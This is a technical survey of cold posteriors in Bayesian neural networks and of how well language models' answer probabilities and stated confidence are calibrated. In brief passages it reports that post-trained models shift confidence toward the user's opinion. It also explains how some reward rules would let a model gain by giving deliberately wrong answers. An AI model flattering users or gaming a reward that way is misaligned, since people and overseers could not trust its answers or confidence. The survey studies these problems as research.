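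Outside classification, the best temperature varies more. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that agents learning simplified Atari games with a Bayesian network scored higher at lower temperatures, across five values of T. Game scores do not measure whether the agents' uncertainty was accurate. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) targets a posterior with T far above 1 because a flatter distribution is easier to sample. The paper calls this a "cold posterior trick", although the usual term is a warm posterior. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) tests a Bayesian network that generates data, using four widths of prior. As the prior became stronger, the temperature that brought the generated data closest to the true distribution fell from above 1 to below 1.

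## Experiments that test why cold posteriors help

If cooling the posterior improves predictions, that points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the inference. Since Wenzel and colleagues reported their results, researchers have produced cold posterior effects from each kind of fault, but it is still unclear which kind explains the original results.

### Labels cleaner than the model expects

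The simplest demonstration is in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, by Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020). They drew a curve from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, and took 100 points on it with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then fitted the points using the correct prior over curves and three assumed noise levels. The log loss was lowest at some T below 1 when the assumed standard deviation was 1, at T = 1 when it was the correct 0.1, and at some T above 1 when it was 0.01. The calculation was exact, so a poor sampler can't explain these results.

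In this model, T multiplies the whole variance of the forecast, including the assumed noise, and does not change its mean. Cooling therefore corrects the assumed noise directly, much as tempering the outcome density did in the running example. A cold posterior over network weights instead changes which networks enter the average, while each network still forecasts with its own probabilities. The experiment shows that the direction of the best correction can depend on the noise, but not whether the same is true for networks.

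A standard classifier has no noise setting to adjust. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, show how it can still expect too much noise. Suppose that, before seeing a photograph's label, every combination of class probabilities is equally plausible. With C classes, one observed label raises the average probability of that class to

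2/(C + 1)

With 100 classes this is 2%. Tempering the likelihood counts the label 1/T times, and the average becomes

(1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T)

which is 50.5% at T = 0.01. A real network has a different prior, and similar photographs inform one another, so these are not its actual confidences. But someone who knew that the labels had been carefully checked would be far more than 2% sure of one.

Kapoor and colleagues then tried building this knowledge into the model instead of cooling the posterior. Their "noisy Dirichlet" model favours networks that are confident about some class on each training photograph, whichever class that is. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network with the ordinary likelihood was most accurate at T = 0.001. With the new model, accuracy was roughly the same at every temperature and close to the best at T = 1. When they corrupted some of the labels, the best temperature for the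 ordinary likelihood depended on how many labels they had corrupted.

The new model has its own noise setting, 0.000001 in this test, which has much the same effect as T. The result shows that an assumption about clean labels can replace cooling, but it is weaker evidence that a wrong assumption about labels was the original problem.

### Annotators who have to agree

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) gives a reason to count each label in a benchmark several times. Suppose a photograph enters the data set only if S annotators independently give it the same label. If a hypothesis gives that label probability p, the chance that all S choose it is p^S. Each photograph in the data set therefore contributes p^S to the likelihood instead of p, which is equivalent to using a learning rate of η = S.

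Suppose three annotators each label a photograph "cat" or "dog". One hypothesis gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.6. A single "cat" label favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1.5, and three "cat" labels favour it by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Under the first hypothesis, all three annotators say "cat" with probability 0.729, all three say "dog" with probability 0.001, and they disagree with probability 0.27. If the photograph is truly ambiguous, so that both labels are equally likely, they disagree 75% of the time. Collectors who keep only unanimously labelled photographs therefore discard most of the ambiguous ones.

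Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. The test compared 12,500 images chosen at random with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and log loss by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set, but by only about 20% on the random set.

In another test, the network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that about 50 people had each labeled. Cooling helped a great deal when the network used one label per photograph, but hardly at all when it used all 50. Using all 50 may look like tempering, since it makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger. Aitchison accepts the similarity but replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway.

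Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) showed in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the extra labels were not needed. Taking one label per photograph, moving a tenth of its weight to the other classes, and multiplying the log-likelihood by 50 also helped to remove the cold posterior effect. So did using 10 labels per photograph instead of 50, which suggests that the network needed a stronger likelihood but not one that matched the number of annotators. They also found that Aitchison's code had used data augmentation. Without it, T = 1 was close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, although both datasets are curated.

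Their most telling test used networks as annotators. They trained a classifier, drew labels from several copies of it, and kept only the photographs on which the copies agreed. Cooling helped when they filtered both the training and test sets this way, but not when they filtered only the training set. Aitchison had found something similar in simulated data, where the best temperature stayed near 1 if the test score included the rejected cases.

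Tuning a temperature on a benchmark that keeps only images with unanimous labels can make a network overconfident on ordinary photographs. Suppose a network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9, and a single annotator would say "cat" 90% of the time. If only photographs on which three annotators agree are kept, the label is "cat" for 99.9% of them (0.729 out of 0.730). The network's 0.9 is then much too low for the filtered test set, and a colder posterior scores better. On ordinary photographs 0.9 was correct, so the colder forecast would be too high.

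### What augmentation does to the evidence

Izmailov and colleagues had traced most of the effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues worked out what a stochastic-gradient sampler is then sampling from. At each step it sees one randomly altered version of each photograph in the batch. If there are K possible versions, the steps on average follow the slope of

prior × product over photographs and versions of p(label | version)^(1/K)

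Each version counts as 1/K of an observation. If the network's predictions for the versions were unrelated, each would deserve to count in full, and T = 1/K would restore this. If the versions were all identical, they would add no information and the sampler's count would already be right. Real augmentations lie somewhere in between, so the theory predicts that more varied ones need colder posteriors. This is what Kapoor and colleagues found on CIFAR-10:

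| Augmentation | Approximate number of versions | Temperature with the best log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a very diverse mixture of distortions | not given | 0.0001 or lower |

Another objection to augmentation is that the sampler's formula isn't a proper likelihood, because its probabilities can sum to less than one. Suppose the network must choose between "cat" and "dog", and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one version of a photograph and 0.1 for the other. The formula gives "cat" √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and "dog" the same, for a total of 0.6. If this defect caused the cold posterior effect, using a likelihood that sums to one should remove the effect.

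Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built two likelihoods that average a network's outputs over augmented versions of each photograph. One averages the probabilities, and the other averages the scores before turning them into probabilities. They tried each with a fixed set of eight versions per photograph and with fresh random versions. On CIFAR-10, cooling still helped in three of the four cases. The exception was averaging scores over a fixed set, which predicted much worse than the others. The best result came from averaging probabilities over fresh versions at T = 0.001.

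Nabarro and colleagues argue that augmentation improves predictions so much that a model which includes it is probably closer to the truth. They suggest that the absence of the cold posterior effect without augmentation may therefore be the artefact, rather than its presence with augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the labels badly, since nobody labelled a photograph by considering all its altered versions.

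The experiment rules out the explanation that cooling only repairs an improper likelihood. It is less informative about whether the model undercounts the evidence, because each photograph still has one label from one annotator under both new likelihoods.

### Is the prior to blame?

The likelihood has one factor for each photograph and the prior enters only once, so the prior matters more when there are fewer photographs. Noci and colleagues used this to test the prior's role. On the full SVHN dataset, without augmentation, T = 1 was close to optimal. On random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 photographs, cooling helped, and it helped more on the smaller ones. They kept the number of sampling steps the same. Small subsets of handwritten digits and film reviews showed the same pattern, but subsets of CIFAR-10 showed almost no effect.

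Noci and colleagues suspect that the usual normal prior spreads too much of its probability over complicated functions, as a toy problem suggests. The data were two round clusters of points, for which the ideal boundary is a straight line. With 32 points, a small network drew a more complicated boundary at T = 1 than at T = 0.01. Lowering T removes probability from the huge number of worse settings far from the peak of the posterior. The peak stays in the same place because cooling raises the prior and the likelihood to the same power.

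I'd hesitate to call this proof, but the subsets do make it hard to exonerate the prior.

A likelihood that underweights clean labels would also do the most harm when labels are scarce, so the test can't fully separate the two explanations.

Changing the prior has given mixed results. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues tried heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few large weights. According to Noci and colleagues, these priors improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, they could remove the effect but improved predictions less. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights in a filter improved predictions on CIFAR-10 but, as Nabarro and colleagues point out, increased the effect. If a poor prior were the only cause, a better one should have reduced it.

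### Underfitting, and the cold posterior as an ordinary posterior

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it could fit the training data better and predict better too. A short calculation shows why this is plausible when only the likelihood is tempered. As η rises, the average log-likelihood of the training data under the posterior changes at a rate equal to

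the posterior variance of the log-likelihood

A variance is never negative, so raising η never worsens the average fit to the training data. If predictions also improve, the posterior at η = 1 was underfitting. This is nearly true by definition, but it distinguishes the networks from Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where Bayes' rule fit the noise and a smaller η helped.

Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model. For a classifier, one way to construct that model starts from the sum

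Z(x, θ) = sum over labels of p(y | x, θ)^η

The cold posterior can then be split into two parts:

π(θ) × ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^η = [π(θ) × ∏ Z(xᵢ, θ)] × ∏ [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^η / Z(xᵢ, θ)]

The last product is a proper likelihood, because each factor sums to one over the labels. The first bracket is a new prior. With two classes and η = 3, Z is 0.73 for a network that gives one class 0.9, and 0.25 for a network that gives each class 0.5. The new prior therefore favours networks that are confident on the training inputs, as the noisy Dirichlet model does. These values of Z are also the probabilities that Aitchison's three annotators agree, so the new prior can naturally be read as taking into account that the photographs passed the vote.

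This weakens the objection that cooling abandons Bayesian inference, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated. The new prior depends on which inputs are in the training set. The new model would also forecast with p^η/Z, which turns 0.9 into 0.999, but people who use cold posteriors normally take only the weights from this model and keep the original model's forecast of 0.9.

### Approximations that spread predictions too widely

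Many Bayesian neural networks use mean-field variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest normal distribution in which all the weights are independent. This method is known to give individual weights too little variance, which would seem to call for warming the posterior. But Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that its predictions can still have too much variance.

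Suppose a regression has two coefficients, each with a normal prior of variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and both inputs equal 1 in all 99 observations. The data then determine the sum of the coefficients quite well but contain no information about their difference.

| Variance | Exact posterior | Mean-field, T = 1 | Mean-field, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coefficient | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
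| Predicted mean at inputs (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Predicted mean at inputs (1, −1) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the exact posterior, if one coefficient is too high, the other is probably too low, and the errors cancel in the sum. The mean-field approximation treats the errors as independent, so they can't cancel. Its variance is twice too large at the training inputs and 100 times too small at the unfamiliar ones. Cooling to T = 0.5 corrects the variance at the training inputs but makes it even smaller at the unfamiliar ones.

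Odgers and colleagues prove that the pattern holds generally in Bayesian linear regression. If the mean-field version gives too little predictive variance in some directions, it gives too much in the directions where the training data concentrate. Its expected predictive variance is therefore too large for a new input from the same source as the training data. They confirm this on simulated and real regression tasks.

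Cheng and colleagues looked for such differences in neural networks. They compared seven approximate methods, each with four families of prior, on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. For every combination they varied T from 1 down to 0.0000001 and repeated the run three times. None of the runs used data augmentation.

| Method | Effect of cooling | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field (two versions) | Clear improvement | Weakest, even at the best temperatures |
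| Laplace, a normal approximation around one trained network | Varies | Good log loss, poor calibration error |
| Groups of networks pushed apart in their weights | Little change | Often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Groups of networks pushed apart in their predictions | Slight improvement | Often as good as ordinary training or better |

The likelihood and the data were the same for every method, so the differences between the rows probably come from the approximations. The prior family made little difference, but the study is less informative about priors because the four families had fixed settings and differed mainly in their tails. Cheng and colleagues also chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may have worsened the calibration scores.

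None of this explains the results of the original experiments, which used a sampler that doesn't force the weights to be independent. But it does mean that when a mean-field network performs best at a low temperature, that result may be weak evidence about the model itself.

### Cooling and calibration

Better accuracy from cooling doesn't guarantee better calibration. Cooling can correct an average forecast that is too cautious at T = 1, but too much cooling makes the forecast overconfident, like that of a single trained network.

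The measurements loosely fit this. In the full-batch runs on film reviews, T = 1 was best for accuracy but not for calibration error. On clothing images without augmentation, Fortuin and colleagues found that cooling raised accuracy by about 0.25%, but Kapoor and colleagues note that calibration generally showed no such gain. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, cold posteriors mostly improved all four scores or left them unchanged, and the results were least consistent for the Laplace approximation.

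The relative size of forecasting mistakes also depends on the score. Nabarro and colleagues compare two mistakes: forecasting 40% for something that happens 60% of the time, and forecasting 0.001% for something that happens 0.1% of the time. The first mistake is about 200 times as large as the second in calibration error, but only about 22 times as large in expected log loss. An overseer who worries about rare disasters may give the second mistake more weight than either score does, because that forecast is too low by a factor of 100. The second mistake would have almost no effect on a temperature tuned to minimise calibration error.

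### Why statisticians warm posteriors and neural network researchers cool them

Differences in noise explain much of the apparent conflict. In a normal model with a fixed variance, the learning rate η that corrects the intervals is the assumed variance divided by the true variance, so η must be below 1 if the analyst assumes too little noise and above 1 if they assume too much. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the informative points had twice the noise variance of the best-fitting hypothesis. In CIFAR-10, people had checked the labels, and there was very little noise.

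The best evidence for this reading comes from experiments that change only the noise. Adlam and colleagues moved the best temperature from one side of 1 to the other by changing the noise the model assumes. Aitchison instead kept the network the same and added wrong labels to CIFAR-10. Cooling helped when few labels were wrong, but the benefit vanished as more were added, and eventually temperatures near 1 did better than cold ones.

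The formula doesn't apply to classifiers, though. In the running example, every hypothesis has the wrong variance built in, so the mismatch lasts however much data the analyst collects. A network can learn that labels are clean by giving them probabilities near 1. If some setting of its weights gives the right probabilities, η = 1 is the best choice according to the large-sample theory. Any excess noise then comes from the prior and from having few labels relative to the number of weights, and it should gradually shrink with more data. This is consistent with the results on the SVHN subsets, where cooling helped less as the sample grew.

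Several results still don't fit the clean-label explanation. Cooling barely helped on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN sets without augmentation, though it should have if clean labels were enough to require it. It had a clear effect on a small subset of SVHN but not on a small subset of CIFAR-10, whose labels are just as clean. Label noise also can't explain why mean-field networks need cooling when other methods with the same likelihood hardly do. Nobody has shown which assumption about labels would remove the effect that Nabarro and colleagues found with valid augmentation likelihoods.

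An analyst therefore can't work out what went wrong from the temperature that performs best on a validation set. A value of 0.01 could result from clean labels, varied augmentation, a poor prior or a crude approximation. In the mean-field example, the temperature that corrected the variance at familiar inputs left it 200 times too small at unfamiliar ones. A validation set drawn from the familiar inputs would not have revealed this error.

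## Measurements of the confidence that language models express

The experiments on cold posteriors averaged forecasts from many settings of a network's weights. A language model normally answers from a single setting, fixed when training ended. It still produces probabilities, and researchers measure its confidence in three ways.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer to a question is a single letter, the probability of that letter is the answer probability. Longer answers are harder to score this way, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the question many times and group the answers by meaning. If 35 out of 50 answers name Paris, the agreement is 70%. Researchers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to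 be right. The number it writes in reply, such as 90%, is its stated confidence.

All three numbers come from the same setting of the network's weights, so none of them is a posterior over hypotheses. The theorems on the learning rate η don't apply to them directly, because there is no distribution over weights for η to sharpen or flatten. Their calibration depends on how the developer trained the network and on what people ask it.

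### Does post-training still damage calibration?

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and co-authors found that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4's calibration worse.

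*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation and a large test. Pretraining minimises log loss, which penalises miscalibration. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most common answer to each question 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from that answer to the others would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. If the network can easily learn this correction, pretraining should already have made it.

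Nakkiran and colleagues proved that agreement is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, but have only partial proofs. To make such a correction, the network must have, before it writes the first token, some estimate of how often it will give each answer. This is plausible for the capital of France but not for a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for pretrained models that answer straight away, but not for models that write out their reasoning first or models trained on rewards that don't penalise miscalibration.

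They tested this in over 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and mathematics, sampling 50 answers per question. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered straight away, including some with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on people's preferences. The type of training therefore seems to matter more than whether it happens during or after pretraining.

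Written-out reasoning caused a different error. On school mathematics, a pretrained model's most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it, so the agreement was too low as a measure of confidence.

The old finding therefore still held in 2025 for agreement in open models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports the same contrast between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, and that rephrasing a question changed the chat version's answers more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the damage as current and lists several causes. Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. They also tend to shift their confidence towards the user's opinion. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so training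 for a high score encourages guessing.

The finding doesn't apply to stated confidence. Pretrained models have had little training in reporting how sure they are. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the stated confidence of a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters was very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.53, or 53 percentage points. They also cite earlier work in which the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their answer probabilities.

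### Stated confidence in recent models

A model that states the same confidence for every answer, like the one that gave every film review 50%, can have a calibration error of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore use a Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% would score 0.21, while a model that gave 100% to right answers and 0% to wrong ones would score 0.

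ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

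Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have scored 0.143, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four question categories.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and when spotting invented answers, but all except one small model were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence responds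 to difficulty but not strongly enough.

One test of stated confidence uses a task in which the true probabilities are known. The model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables provide the correct probability. At the hardest setting, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the correct figure was 9.6%.

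Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far better calibrated on this test than chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, while chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% chance of being right. For every ten-point increase in question difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. It grew by almost ten points in Claude Haiku 3, which means that model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

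Models are less well calibrated on much harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert questions, and its leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. At its release, models were right less than 10% of the time and had errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026, the top entry was right 54.8% of the time with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up was right 46.5% of the time with an error of 20. Claude Opus 4.6, which was slightly too cautious in another test, was right 34% of the time in February 2026 and had an error of 46 points, according to figures reproduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026).

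Part of that error comes from how the organisers chose the questions. They accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 80% confidence in each of a thousand answers, of which 200 are wrong. If the organisers kept only those 200 questions, the model would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. Newer models weren't used to filter the questions, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes. Faulty answer keys also make models look overconfident, and in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Still, these two problems seem unlikely to explain errors of 40 or 50 points in models released long after the questions were filtered.

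Developers' reports use the word "calibration" more loosely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. It explains calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model could do both and still be right on only 80% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence.

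### Forecasting tournaments

Questions about future events are useful tests because no model can have seen the answers in training. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), leading models had Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22, close to those of prediction-market prices, and a lower calibration error than the market. Systems built on such models have since improved quickly. In Metaculus tournaments, a team of the best bots lost to a professional team by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 points, within the margin of error, in spring 2026. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with an elite group of human forecasters, though the most recent human forecasts were from 2024.

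These results are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem, because a forecaster with worse calibration can have a better Brier score. For events that happen half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another who says either 90% or 10%, and picks the right side 80% of the time, is overconfident by ten points but has a better score of 0.17. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also warns about comparing raw Brier scores between kinds of event.

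A system can also be well calibrated by copying other forecasts. Many ForecastBench entrants see the market price before they forecast, and one that copied the price would be exactly as well calibrated as the market. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably did better.

### Temperature scaling in a changed setting

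The standard way to correct a model's answer probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often more effective than changes to training, and Mattei and Loureiro cite studies that use it to restore calibration lost in post-training. The method works well when the new questions resemble the labelled examples.

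Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always scores the one it picks 3 higher than the other. The odds are then e³, or about 20 to 1, which means 95% confidence. If the model is right 80% of the time, the odds should be 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so dividing the scores by 3/1.39 = 2.16 lowers the confidence to the correct 80%.

Now the analyst uses the model on a harder kind of question, where the gap is still 3 but accuracy is 60%. The odds should be 1.5 to 1, which has a logarithm of 0.405, so the right divisor is 3/0.405, or about 7.4. With the old divisor, the model's confidence is still 80%, which is 20 points too high. If accuracy fell to 40%, no divisor would work, because dividing by a positive number never takes confidence in the chosen answer below 50%.

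The old divisor would remain correct if the score gap shrank to 0.88 on the harder questions. Temperature scaling therefore transfers to a new setting only if the raw scores already fall by the right amount as accuracy falls. The hard-easy effect suggests that stated confidence usually falls too little as questions get harder, and there is little reason to expect raw scores to fall by exactly the right amount either.

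A constant also can't change which answers a model prefers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested this on a different task, in which a model must produce values that follow a given distribution. On ten of twelve models, fine-tuning matched the distribution better than any temperature, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt afterwards.

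Stated confidence comes without scores, but an analyst can convert it to log odds and fit a multiplier and a constant shift, a method called Platt scaling. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried this on a forecasting system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no statistically clear gain, although it had helped a little with another model in preliminary tests.

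### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Damani and colleagues changed the training instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They had the model state a confidence q as well, and subtracted its Brier score:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − outcome)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

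p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by giving a worse answer whose quality is easier to predict.

Some other scoring rules do create an incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer. With the Brier score alone, such an answer gets the best possible reward if its stated confidence is 0%. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness to the logarithmic score doesn't remove the incentive. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to suitably scaled scoring rules with a bounded penalty, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

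They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, both alone and with separate tools trained to predict when that second model's answers were right.

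| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Average calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, stated | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same model, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| The same model, simple probe of its internal state | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The same model, second network trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.24 |
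| Reward that includes the Brier score, stated | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to state almost 100% confidence in every answer. It answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100%. The same is true on the other datasets, where it was right 53.9% of the time and both measures were 0.46. Its calibration on HotpotQA was better than the pretrained model's only because more of its answers were right.

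The new reward barely reduced accuracy (62.1% on HotpotQA) and nearly removed the calibration error there. It improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones more modestly. The Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for stating 62% confidence in every answer. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

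Every repair lost much of its benefit on unfamiliar questions. The second network's error more than tripled, from 0.07 to 0.24, although average accuracy fell by only nine points. The average probably includes datasets that are much easier or much harder than HotpotQA, and no single correction could work for all of them. The new reward did best in both columns, but its average gap of 21 points is still large. When the researchers sampled several incompatible answers to the same question in the other datasets, the confidence in those answers often added up to more than 100%.

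A second experiment, with training on mathematics, gave a similar result. The error on mathematics was 0.10 for both the new reward and the second network. On other subjects, it rose to 0.25 for the new reward and 0.33 for the second network. Showing the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training lowered the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

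Later methods build on the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score from a reward for correctness. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training led a model to express low confidence in most of its errors without harming its reasoning. Its researchers think that the pretrained network already contained the uncertainty signal, and that training mainly improved how the last layers turn it into words.

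### Bayesian adapters

One group of repairs does use a posterior over weights. Companies often adapt a large model to a new task with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. With few training examples, many adapters fit the data almost equally well, so it makes sense to average over them. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, a method for doing this. The paper argues that Bayesian methods have less to offer in pretraining, where the data are so plentiful that models are already reasonably calibrated.

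Laplace-LoRA first trains an adapter in the usual way and then puts a normal distribution around it. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the formula, which for a single weight is

variance = 1/(F + λ)

F measures how sharply the training data determine the weight, and λ is the inverse of the prior variance. A learning rate η would multiply F, giving 1/(ηF + λ). The formula has no such multiplier, so Laplace-LoRA uses η = 1, and its results don't show whether tempering would help.

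The uncertainty about the weights makes the scores uncertain, and averaging over them lowers the confidence. For two answers, a standard approximation divides the average score gap by

√(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the gap. In the earlier example with a gap of 3, a variance of about 9 reduces the confidence from 95% to 80%, and a variance of about 137 reduces it to 60%. Averaging therefore works like temperature scaling with a different divisor for each question. This could solve the problem of the changed setting, but only if v rises by the right amount when accuracy falls. The variance reflects uncertainty about the adapter and not about the frozen weights. If a question exploits a mistake that the model learned in pretraining, every plausible adapter may agree on the wrong answer, and v will be small.

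The more recent *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ordinary adapter with a probabilistic one and needs only about 1.2 times the resources to train. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it reduced calibration error by 84% in the best case and kept accuracy competitive, including on data from outside the training distribution.

### Do language models update by Bayes' rule?

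A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, but its answers change with the evidence in the prompt. Researchers can compare these changes with Bayes' rule. A learning rate has a natural meaning in this comparison, even though the network contains no explicit posterior.

The simplest test uses coin tosses. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models start with biased expectations about coins and tend to ignore explicit instructions about a coin's bias. But once they see tosses, they update their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the remaining error comes from their initial expectations.

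A single prediction doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses as its yardstick an ideal observer with a uniform prior, who after seeing k heads in n tosses gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 70% after 6 heads in 8 tosses and 74% after 48 heads in 64 tosses. If eight tails follow, the first figure drops to 39% and the second to 66%. Someone who reads a stated confidence of about 70% can't tell which of these situations the model is in, or how far one more document should change that confidence.

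To estimate a learning rate, a researcher needs evidence of known strength. Economists who study how people update use a regression from 1980 by David Grether, which *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applies to human subjects:

log posterior odds = α × (log likelihood ratio) + β × (log prior odds)

Bayes' rule has α = β = 1. When β = 1, α is the learning rate η, and a person with α below 1 reacts too weakly to the evidence. When α = β, both equal 1/T, where T is the posterior temperature.

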